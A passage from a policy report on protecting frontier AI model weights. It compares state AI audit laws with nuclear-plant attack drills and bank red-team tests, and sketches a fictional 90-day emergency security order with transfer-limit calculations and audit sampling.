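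The bill also regulates the auditor's access, the audit report, how long to keep the report and what to publish, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified who can act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. That protection is reasonable because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers, but if a company can withhold too much, outsiders will not be able to judge whether the audit was thorough.

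The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley compares with the Illinois law, have a similar problem. To limit it, the Act requires that the auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

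The EU law also gives a platform one month after a bad finding to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so. In Illinois, the formal sanction for non-compliance is a civil penalty, so a critical audit would probably matter most as evidence for the Attorney General. A court case could take many months, and a fine would not fix the weakness in the developer's security.

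An annual audit is also poorly timed for an emergency. If a threat changed in February, the auditor might not examine the response until the following January. A 90-day emergency measure could begin and end between two audits.

### Following a plan and stopping an attacker

A developer can follow its plan and still have poor security. Suppose it promises that two managers will approve every copy of its weights. An auditor could match each copy in the log to two signatures and correctly report full compliance. Meanwhile, an attacker could be copying the weights through an unpatched server that leaves no entry in the log. To find that weakness, someone would have to examine the whole system or try to break in.

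Financial auditors had a similar problem in 1938, when it emerged that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million in assets that did not exist. Much of this was inventory in imaginary warehouses. The auditors had checked the paperwork, but accepted practice at the time did not require them to inspect the inventory.

Auditing a developer against its own plan may also encourage weaker plans. A company can fail an audit if it promises to install urgent patches within 48 hours, but it will almost always pass if it promises only "appropriate and timely" patching. The nuclear regulator reduced this problem by defining the attack that each plant had to be able to defeat and approving each plant's plan.

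New York may come closer to this than the other two states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre could point out that a plan would not stop a likely attacker, though DIGIT might not be able to make the developer improve the plan.

### Auditors without an agreed standard

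Critics of mandatory audits can argue that there is no established profession to carry them out and no agreed standard to apply. RAND did not intend its lists of security measures as a compliance standard. Few people understand how to secure a frontier training system, and many of them work for the developers. Two auditors might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and no accepted test would show which was right. Outside reviewers can also depend on the developer for evidence, as METR and Redwood did when they examined records supplied by OpenAI.

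California has started to address the shortage of auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) notes that a March draft banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure. A legislative summary that CalMatters published before the bill's final passage adds that auditors could not punish employees for whistleblowing. The state could remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules. However, an honest auditor may still lack the skills to assess a frontier developer's security.

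On the same day, Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems. Trade associations opposed the bill. Before it passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organisations as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. CIO Dive describes their task more narrowly, as checking compliance with state law. If the committee is right, such an organisation could assess whether a developer's security would stop a particular attacker, which is more useful to know after a threat changes than whether the developer complies with state law.

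Supporters of audits can also point to the history of accounting. In the 1930s, US law began requiring independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, but the accounting profession did not adopt general auditing standards until 1948. Demand for audits helped create the profession. This history also partly supports the critics, because investors in McKesson & Robbins relied on a weak audit while the profession still lacked those standards.

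*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes limiting that danger by having auditors state how much assurance they can give, on a scale from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Some checks do not need a new profession, because existing security firms can already establish who has access to a server, whether a patch is installed and whether logs are complete. The lack of standards is a good reason not to let an auditor certify a developer as "secure", but these simpler checks need not wait for standards.

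### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Politicians in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that put states with laws he opposed at risk of losing federal broadband funding, as Government Technology reported. The order also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

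An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Only Congress can override one, directly or by authorizing a federal agency to do so, though a court can strike one down as unconstitutional. Congress apparently had not overridden these laws by mid-November 2026, when New York was still preparing to enforce its Act. California, New York and Illinois all went ahead with AI legislation after the December order.

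The federal government can also override parts of SB 53 without a new statute. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an agency could weaken the law through the terms of its AI service contracts.

The states allow federal reporting rules to replace their own. California and New York can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then follow the federal standard, although New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois must recognise equivalent federal requirements for audits too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal key practices of October 2026 would probably not qualify, because they make reporting to the government voluntary and set no firm deadline.

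## Attack drills at nuclear plants and banks

An audit like the one Illinois will require may not show whether a developer's security plan would stop an attacker. A drill tests this more directly, because people playing the attackers try to get past the defences. US nuclear plants hold mock armed attacks, and banks in Britain and the European Union hire hackers to attack their live systems. Governments and AI companies have so far relied more on talking through imagined incidents than on such drills.

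### A mock attack on a nuclear plant

In the NRC's drills, called force-on-force exercises, a plant's guards try to stop mock attackers from reaching a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The design basis threat, the attack that every plant must be able to defeat, limits the attackers' numbers, weapons and tactics.

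The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an inspection worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then worked with advisers from US Special Operations Command to write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.

The plant needs two guard forces during the exercise, one to take part and one to keep protecting the site. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* gives this as one reason for telling plants about the exercise in advance. Participants' weapons fire laser beams, and sensors on their bodies register hits. The plant also supplies controllers, who follow the participants, keep them safe and enforce the rules.

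The NRC then puts each exercise into one of four categories. The table gives the results for 2025 and for 2023, from NRC figures.

| Result | Meaning | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence successfully | 33 | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but attackers "destroyed" part of it | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant did not show that it could carry out its approved defence | 1 | 2 |
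| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so the result is unreliable | 1 | 0 |

NRC officials told GAO that inspectors who find a problem do not leave until the plant has corrected it or put adequate compensatory measures in place (*Nuclear Power Plants*, 2006). GAO saw this happen at one site. The site's defences looked impressive and resembled those at other sites, but attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. In two of the exercises, attackers reached their targets, though it was unclear whether guards had "shot" the attackers first.

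The inspectors stayed until the plant had installed extra equipment. Over the next six months the company spent $37 million on improvements such as raising guard posts and demolishing buildings that attackers could hide behind. The plant then passed a second inspection. A paper review would probably have missed the problem because the site had the same kinds of barriers, cameras and guard posts as other plants.

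### Failures in the 1990s

The NRC ran its first regular programme of these exercises from 1991 to 2001. No law required them, and each plant had one about every eight years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, counts 27 failures among the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%. He adds in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that plants had strengthened their security before the tests.

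GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed all 80 reports from the programme and found a lower rate, with 29 plants (36%) losing at least one exercise. Of the 45 plants that had added guards, training or barriers to prepare for the exercises, 10 (22%) lost at least once, compared with 19 (54%) of the 35 that reportedly relied on their normal defences.

The second group probably included some plants with extra guards. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80%, but the reports mentioned only 11 such cases. If he was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations used the usual number of guards, so GAO must have put at least seven in the wrong group. The failure rate for plants with their usual number of guards may therefore have been higher than 54%.

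The attackers were also weaker than they should have been. Many were off-duty guards or plant managers who had not been trained to attack. They usually carried rubber guns, so controllers had to guess who had hit whom. The NRC never tested some of the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have produced too many failures and might have ended the programme.

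The NRC ended its programme of attack drills at nuclear plants in 1998, citing a shrinking budget and doubts about its legal authority, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants*. According to Lyman, staff who disagreed took their concerns to the press. In November, the NRC's chairman ordered the programme's return (NRC, 1998).

### Drills suspended when the threat rose

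After 11 September 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises again. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the exercises would have distracted guards who were on the highest alert. The NRC's security staff were also busy writing advisories and orders. The NRC held discussion-based drills at seven plants in summer 2002 and resumed live exercises as a pilot in February 2003.

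Full inspections began in November 2004, more than two years after the deadline for the interim measures, and the NRC took another three years to reach every plant. Waiting was reasonable, but it meant the NRC could not use the exercises to check how well most plants had carried out the 2002 order while the order was new. An AI developer's security staff would face a similar conflict if an authority demanded new safeguards and a realistic drill in the same week.

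Congress made the exercises mandatory in 2005. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Security evaluations* requires the NRC to evaluate plants at least once every three years, simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and limit conflicts of interest. By 2005 the NRC had changed much of what GAO had criticized.

| | 1991 to 2001 | After November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About every 8 years | Every 3 years |
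| Advance notice | Up to 12 months | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Attackers | Guards, managers and police, mostly without suitable training | A team trained to NRC standards |
| Weapons | Mostly rubber guns | Lasers |
| Attack | Parts of the design basis threat left out | Vehicle bombs, explosives and help from an insider included |

From 2018 to 2025, zero to two exercises a year were ineffective. Even Lyman accepts that plants have improved significantly since the 1990s, though he estimates that 5% to 10% still fail each year. Most of the improvement is probably real, since the attackers are now stronger.

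The results are less informative about any single plant. If a plant's guards would lose to three out of ten attacks of this kind, they would still win two independent exercises about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the NRC would not run another exercise there for three years. A loss is much more informative than a win because it usually reveals a specific weakness that the plant can fix.

### Advance warning and artificial limits

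Eight weeks is long enough for a plant to train its guards harder than usual. In November 2000, the NRC banned extra guards and barriers for exercises. The Energy Department, which tests its own nuclear sites, handled the problem better by letting sites strengthen their defences before a drill, requiring them to keep the improvements permanently, and sending inspectors back to check. A regulator could apply the same rule to an AI developer that tightened its access controls a week before a test.

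In 2006, GAO still found clues that might have helped the defenders. Attacks usually began soon after the agreed start time. During a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that might have revealed the targets, and at another site guards could see the attackers getting into position. Some controllers were volunteers with no background in security.

The exercises also stopped as soon as the guards defeated the attackers. If that happened at the outer fence, inspectors learned nothing about the defences inside. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, suggested letting the attackers continue so that they tested each layer of defence. NRC officials thought the idea was worth considering but had not worked out how to carry it out.

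Force-on-force exercises mainly test guards and physical barriers. Of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections and only five from force-on-force inspections. A company could defend its buildings well and still have weak computer security.

### Attackers from the guards' own company

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often test its own guards. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman (POGO).

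Two years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that Wackenhut and the institute had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards. These steps could not guarantee the separation or the secrecy of the scenarios, and the NRC could not enforce them because they were voluntary. However, inspectors appeared to have adequate ways to spot a rigged exercise.

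In June 2003 the Energy Department offered the NRC an alternative: it would provide the mock attackers, probably from a Wackenhut subsidiary that did not guard nuclear plants. The Inspector General found that NRC staff had left this offer out of the options they gave the commissioners. The industry had worried that a single permanent team would become too good and exceed the design basis threat.

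Wackenhut became part of the security group G4S, and a later NRC document shows that G4S still managed the attackers while also guarding plants. By then the NRC required a clear separation between attackers and guards, and did not let attackers take part in drills at their home sites. These rules reduced the risk of collusion, but G4S still had a commercial interest in its guards looking competent.

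### The end of NRC-run exercises

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and that simulations and time-outs distorted results. Under the proposal, plants could write their own scenarios, but the NRC would choose the targets and routes of attack and approve the final version.

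Staff also planned to limit the difficulty of scenarios with a scoring system designed by the industry, and to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through unguarded openings. They admitted in their paper that scenarios might vary in quality and that people might doubt the NRC's independence.

The commissioners approved most of this in April and went further. Once the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise that each plant runs itself, according to its *Staff Requirements* (2026). It also plans to stop providing the attackers and laser equipment. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the changes to security inspections as a whole will preserve their basic goals with about half the resources used before.

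Lyman considers the plan legally dubious because Congress told the NRC to conduct the evaluations and limit conflicts of interest. The NRC answered that conflicts matter less when the purpose is training rather than passing or failing, according to *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (Gardner, 2026). The NRC is partly right, since a plant has less reason to cheat if nobody records a failure. But the annual report to Congress will also no longer include formal results, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether security is getting worse.

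### How hackers test a bank

Financial regulators use similar drills to test companies' computer systems. The Bank of England launched its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that countries could choose to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies that regulators select, mostly large or important ones, to undergo such a test at least every three years, though regulators can change the interval for a particular company.

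These tests differ from ordinary security scans because they imitate particular attackers and use the bank's live systems. A copy of the network might lack the forgotten server or shared password that lets a real attacker in. A test under DORA has five main steps:

1. The bank sets up a small control team, which manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the network. The regulator approves the scope.
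2. A threat-intelligence firm studies which groups might attack the bank and how. It also looks for information they could use, such as leaked passwords or details of employees. The control team then chooses at least three attack scenarios.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. They might try to gain the ability to make a fraudulent payment, for instance, without actually moving any money. The control team can stop them if they endanger the bank's services.
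4. The control team tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, testers and defenders replay it together, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.
5. The bank gives the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working employee account. The test can then continue to the inner defences, which solves the problem GAO noticed at nuclear plants. The testers must record the help they received, because a bank that stopped them at the first barrier did better than one that never detected them.

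DORA is also stricter about conflicts of interest than the NRC was with Wackenhut. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Other companies may use their own staff if the regulator agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from outside.

TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail result, so the NRC's decision to drop its labels is not necessarily a mistake. The difference is that a European regulator follows the test from the start, receives the findings and sees the repair plan, while independent testers do most of the attacking. At the end, the regulator confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, but does not certify that the bank is secure.

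The Bank of England and other British regulators publish summaries of CBEST results without naming the banks. The same problems keep appearing: weak or badly stored passwords, accounts with more access than they need, unpatched or badly configured systems, and staff whom attackers can trick. Defenders also miss signs of an intruder moving through the network. Attackers can exploit most of these weaknesses without exceptional skill, so an interim order to an AI developer could address several of them quickly.

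Under TIBER-EU, testers cannot bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, so the tests leave out bribery, which RAND lists among the ways to steal model weights. Twelve weeks of testing is also short compared with a state operation that may last years. The attack and replay can take about five months, not counting preparation and intelligence work, so an authority could not use a full test to check a measure due next week.

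### Discussion exercises and live tests at AI companies

On 13 June 2024 CISA led the US government's first exercise with industry on an AI security incident. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing how they would respond to an attack involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September, with a scenario about the financial sector, and used the lessons in a January 2025 guide to sharing information voluntarily.

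A discussion exercise is cheap and can take place within days of a warning. It can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that a company's lawyers would need a week to approve a report. But nobody attacks a real system, so the exercise cannot show whether an alarm or a sandbox works.

A discussion exercise cannot show what tired staff will do at night when a real alert arrives. OpenAI's on-call staff let testing continue after the alert of June 2026, but in such an exercise they might well have said they would stop it.

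OpenAI went beyond discussion in autumn 2026, when it had its own models attack its new training environment and let METR and Redwood Research look for weaknesses in its internal systems. These tests were closer to a bank's attack drills because they involved attempts to break real defences. As far as is publicly known, however, neither was a surprise test of OpenAI's staff, and no regulator chose the scenarios or approved the repairs.

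A developer could adopt more of the banks' method without risking its model weights. Testers could try to copy a harmless file of similar size from the same storage without telling the on-call team. The test would show whether the transfer limits worked and how long staff took to respond, but not whether an employee with legitimate access would accept a bribe.

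## A worked example: an interim order to an AI developer

Suppose that in March 2027 the NSA learns that hackers working for a foreign government can take over the management controllers in a common make of server. A management controller is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that staff use to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. Whoever controls it can control the server, and reinstalling the server's software may not remove them. Four frontier AI developers use these servers in their training clusters, the linked machines on which they train models. Three own their clusters, and the fourth rents one from a cloud company. The manufacturer needs about three weeks to write and test a fix.

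The scenario is fictional, but most parts of the order below come from orders that nuclear plant operators, pipeline operators and federal agencies have already had to follow.

### The power the order assumes

No US agency clearly has the power to issue this order. The draft assumes that Congress has passed a clause like TSA's for an office in the Commerce Department. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a threat to the security of frontier models requires immediate action, the office could, without public comment, order named companies to take specific security measures for up to 90 days. It could fine a company for each day it disobeys.

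The Commerce Department is a realistic choice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three most serious AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would all put a new regulator there and let the government block dangerous models. These and similar proposals mostly grant powers to stop something. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that under the original FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text of the bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), counts the "storage" of a model as a possible source of such a risk, so badly protected weights might qualify. But the secretary would have to connect a theft to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

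Switching off a model would do little to prevent theft in this scenario, because the developer would still have the weights in storage, where the hackers could copy them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. That would limit what a thief could steal later, but the existing weights would remain exposed until the companies finished the repairs.

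Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. In September President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and Wiblin points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. From January, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The first 24 hours

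The secretary needs evidence that the hackers can enter the controllers and that developers use those controllers. The draft does not require proof that the hackers have chosen a target, because by the time such proof exists, they may have copied the weights. If the NSA has only one source, the secretary can still reasonably order the cheap measures due on the first day and postpone the expensive ones until someone confirms the report.

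The office then has to decide which companies to name. Anthropic's draft bill builds on an earlier framework that covers developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That definition might cover all four developers but not the cloud company, which runs the management controllers in the fourth developer's cluster. The order therefore names all five companies and makes each responsible for the systems it controls.

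By the twelfth hour, officials brief two people at each company who already have security clearances. They explain which controllers are affected, what traces an intruder leaves and how to block access. They don't need to explain how the NSA found out. Most of the engineers doing the work won't have clearances, so they receive instructions without the intelligence behind them.

At the same time, the office sends the five companies a confidential advisory listing the measures the order will require. Engineers can start work while government lawyers finish the text. The office serves the order by the twenty-fourth hour.

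### The text of the order

1. The Secretary of Commerce finds that a foreign state group can enter the management controllers described in the classified annex, and that waiting for public comment would expose model weights to theft.
2. This order binds the five companies listed in the annex. Each company must carry out the measures on the systems it controls.
3. Within 24 hours of receiving this order, each company must disconnect the controllers from the internet and from office networks. It must preserve logs, keep memory copies from a sample of affected machines in its own protected storage, and name a contact whom the office can reach at any hour. From then on, it must report any sign of an intruder within 12 hours of finding it.
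4. Within 7 days, each company must remove access to unreleased weights from anyone who has not used it in the past 30 days, and require two people to approve every new copy. It must limit the total outbound traffic from its training and weight-storage networks to 1 megabit a second, apart from transfers that two people approve and record.
5. Within 30 days, each company must install the manufacturer's fix or show that the controllers remain isolated. It must give the office a complete list of affected systems and an attestation signed by a senior officer, and admit the office's auditors.
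6. A company may propose another measure that protects the weights equally well. It must carry out the original measure until the office replies, unless that would endanger people or damage equipment. If the office does not reply within 48 hours, the company may use its alternative until the office does.
7. A company may ask the secretary to reconsider this order within 7 days, and may challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington while it remains in force. A challenge does not suspend the order unless the court says so.
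8. This order expires 90 days after issue. The secretary may renew it once, for up to 90 days, by publishing a new finding that the threat continues.

Clauses 3 to 5 mostly prescribe measures instead of outcomes. TSA moved its pipeline directives toward prescribing outcomes, but it had a year to learn what did not work.

### Sorting measures by speed

RAND's 2024 study recommended that developers keep the weights on fewer, closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. It treated fully isolated networks and physical limits on bandwidth as longer-term work needed to defend against the most capable states. The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer with competent security staff.

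| Measure | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the management controllers from other networks | Hours to 2 days | Staff may have to visit a machine to restart it |
| Remove unused access to weights | 1 to 3 days | Does not stop hackers who control the server itself |
| Require two people to approve each copy | 2 days to 2 weeks | Hackers can bypass approval software from below |
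| Limit outbound traffic at an existing gateway | 3 days to 2 weeks | Small secrets still fit through |
| Find and delete spare copies of weights | 1 to 4 weeks | The company may not know where they all are |
| Fix or replace the controllers | 3 to 8 weeks | Depends on the manufacturer |
| Build hardware-based isolation, such as physically separate networks and chips that keep weights encrypted in use | Many months to years | The company must design it into the site and equipment |

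Only the first and sixth measures deal with the flaw. The others limit what the hackers can take if they are already inside, or stop them from using a stolen employee account instead.

Some companies already have several of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. OpenAI now uses network and cloud barriers that cut an entire training cluster off from the internet. A company with such defences could meet parts of clause 4 by showing the office how it has set them up.

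Hardware-based isolation is poorly suited to a 90-day order, partly because its cost is uncertain. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small pilot project to test whether advanced protection is feasible for running finished models, and what it would cost. The paper also proposes a voluntary partnership in which the NSA would help developers and data centres detect threats. This could make the first day of an emergency much easier, because the NSA would already know some of the engineers and their networks.

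### How much a transfer limit delays a thief

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a thief could send the whole file in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days, slightly longer than the order could last even with a renewal.

That calculation assumes the thief sends the file unchanged. Lossless compression usually shrinks weights by about a third at most, but a thief who accepts a slightly worse model can shrink them further by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits.

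| Size of the stolen copy | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 8 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 4 bits per parameter, 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

Parallel routes weaken the limit further. If a developer keeps the same weights at ten sites and applies a separate 1-megabit limit at each, hackers with access to all ten could send a tenth of the 4-bit copy from each and finish in 4.6 days. If the limit applied to each server and the hackers controlled a thousand servers, they could send a gigabit a second. The draft therefore limits the combined total for all the networks. The developer must also enforce the limit using equipment without the vulnerable controllers, or the hackers could turn it off. A limit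 on network traffic also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive.

The limit is most useful for slowing a theft enough that the security team can detect it. If a copy takes 46 days to send out, the team has 46 daily traffic reports in which to notice it. A thief using the whole allowance would have to send data at a constant rate day and night, which would look odd next to normal research traffic. A thief could send data more slowly, but the copy would then take much longer.

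Researchers would notice the limit too. One megabit a second is 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is enough for logs, charts and most text results but far too little to move a training checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) between data centres, because a checkpoint can be several times larger than the final weights. Two people would have to approve each such transfer, and if a company made dozens a day, they might start approving them without looking. The office should ask for the number of approvals each week and query any sudden increase.

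The same limit would be too low for a popular public model, because 1 megabit a second carries only about 30,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. Clause 4 therefore excludes the machines that serve customers, even though they also hold weights. A developer could limit those machines to slightly more than their normal traffic, but a thief could then copy weights out much faster than 1 megabit a second without exceeding the limit.

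### Alternatives and appeals

The cloud company might have the best reason to use clause 6. Suppose its technicians work in another state and manage thousands of other customers' servers through the same network. If they disconnected the controllers, they could not restart a failed machine until someone drove to the site. The company could propose routing all management traffic through one new gateway, built from different equipment and open only to six named technicians. The office could check this design within two days if it had a few engineers on call.

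The draft lets the company use its alternative if the office misses the 48-hour deadline. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would similarly let a developer deploy its model if the government failed to finish reviewing it on time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The draft's rule gives officials a reason to answer, but it could leave a weak alternative in place for several days. To reduce that risk, the company's head of security should sign a statement that the alternative gives equal protection.

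Proposals differ on when a court should get involved. Anthropic's bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before halting a model. Senators were discussing a version in which companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Asking a judge first makes sense when the government wants to stop a product, since a wrongful ban can do serious damage in a few days. Disconnecting controllers does much less damage, and the hackers could use the time before a hearing to copy the weights. The draft therefore lets the order take effect before a court reviews it. The court could examine the classified annex in private, with cleared lawyers arguing for the company.

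### Auditing 59 systems

After the 30-day deadline, the office has five attestations and five lists of systems. It can check their accuracy by having auditors examine randomly chosen servers.

If 5% of a company's servers do not comply, each randomly chosen server has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all 59 servers in a sample pass is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the sample has a just over 95% chance of including at least one server that fails. With 58 servers, that chance would be just under 95%.

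The result depends on several assumptions:

- The list is complete. A server that the company forgot has no chance of being in the sample, so auditors should compare the list with purchase records and a scan of the network.
- The office draws the sample and announces it only when the auditors arrive. Otherwise the company could fix those 59 servers first.
- Every server has the same chance of selection. Auditors who examine 59 machines in the nearest building could miss a problem in another one.
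- Auditors recognise every failure they see. If they miss half of them, the probability of finding one falls to about 78%, and they would need 119 servers to get back to 95%.

A clean sample does not rule out exposed servers. In a cluster of 12,500 servers, a failure rate slightly below 5% would leave about 600 exposed, and the hackers may need only one. If only one server were exposed, a sample of 59 would have less than a 0.5% chance of including it. Auditors would need to sample 299 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate were 1%.

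The company should therefore scan all its controllers automatically, and the auditors should use the sample to check the results. Auditors should also examine every gateway and every machine that stores weights permanently, since there are few of them and a single failure matters more. In 2025, this kind of check would have caught the Cisco devices that federal agencies had wrongly marked as patched.

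Someone independent also has to do the work. The White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The office could use those firms, but METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. A panel advising California's governor suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The office could likewise assign auditors who have security clearances.

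### A drill with a dummy file

The office arranges a drill between days 40 and 55, after the security staff have finished the most urgent work, to test whether anyone would notice a theft.

Only a few people at the company know about the drill, as in the tests of European banks. They create an untrained model with a trillion parameters and store it with the real weights, under the same access rules. The file has the right size and format and compresses about as well as real weights, but it is worthless because the model has learned nothing.

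Testers first use an ordinary researcher's account to try to send the file to a server that the office controls. If the on-call team stops them, they try again from a management controller on a spare server, as the real hackers might. This time they round the file's numbers to 4 bits, split the file into pieces, and send the pieces slowly by several routes. The people who know about the drill can stop it at any point, and the testers never touch the real weights.

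The office records how long an alarm takes to sound, how long a person takes to stop the transfer, and how much of the file has left by then. If staff take an hour to respond and the 1-megabit-per-second limit works, the testers get 450 megabytes, or about 0.02% of the file. Without the limit, over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, they would get 450 gigabytes, more than a fifth of the file. A slow response therefore matters much less if the limit works, and the drill would show whether it does.

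### From day 60 to expiry

On day 60 the office reviews the audit, the drill and any new intelligence. If all five companies have fixed their controllers and nobody has found an intruder, the secretary can end the order early. If one company is waiting for replacement parts, the secretary can renew the order for that company alone.

The office may also conclude that developers should always keep management controllers on a separate network. That would be a permanent requirement, so it needs a normal rule. If the office proposed the rule on day 30 and took comments for 60 days, it would have another 60 days to read them and publish a final version by day 150, so that the rule could take effect on day 180, when a renewed order would expire. That is very little time, and the office might well miss the deadline.

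If it did, the requirement would lapse, and the secretary could not issue the same order again without a new threat. Companies could then have no binding duty for a few months. This gap would still be better than the pipeline directives' annual renewals, because most companies would have no reason to reconnect controllers they had just isolated, and the office would have a strong reason to finish the rule.

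### Mistakes made in a hurry

Rushed security work can cause serious damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An order that made five companies change thousands of servers in the same week could cause similar trouble, especially if the instructions contained an error.

The draft limits this danger by putting easily reversed measures first. A technician can reconnect a controller in minutes if something goes wrong. Deleting copies of weights or rewriting a controller's built-in software is harder to undo, so the draft gives companies 30 days for the software fix and does not require them to delete anything. Companies should also try each change on a few dozen servers before applying it to the rest, even if this takes several hours of the first day.

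A copy of a training server's memory can help investigators find an intruder, but it may also contain model weights and encryption keys. CISA had federal agencies send it memory copies from their Cisco firewalls. If AI developers did the same with training servers, they would put new copies of the weights on a government network. Clause 3 therefore requires companies to keep the memory copies in their own protected storage, where the office's analysts can examine them.

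A failed training run might waste several days of a developer's computing, but nobody can recall a stolen model. That difference justifies changing the controllers quickly, but not changing every part of the training system at once, because engineers might then be unable to tell which change caused a failure.

### What the order would give away

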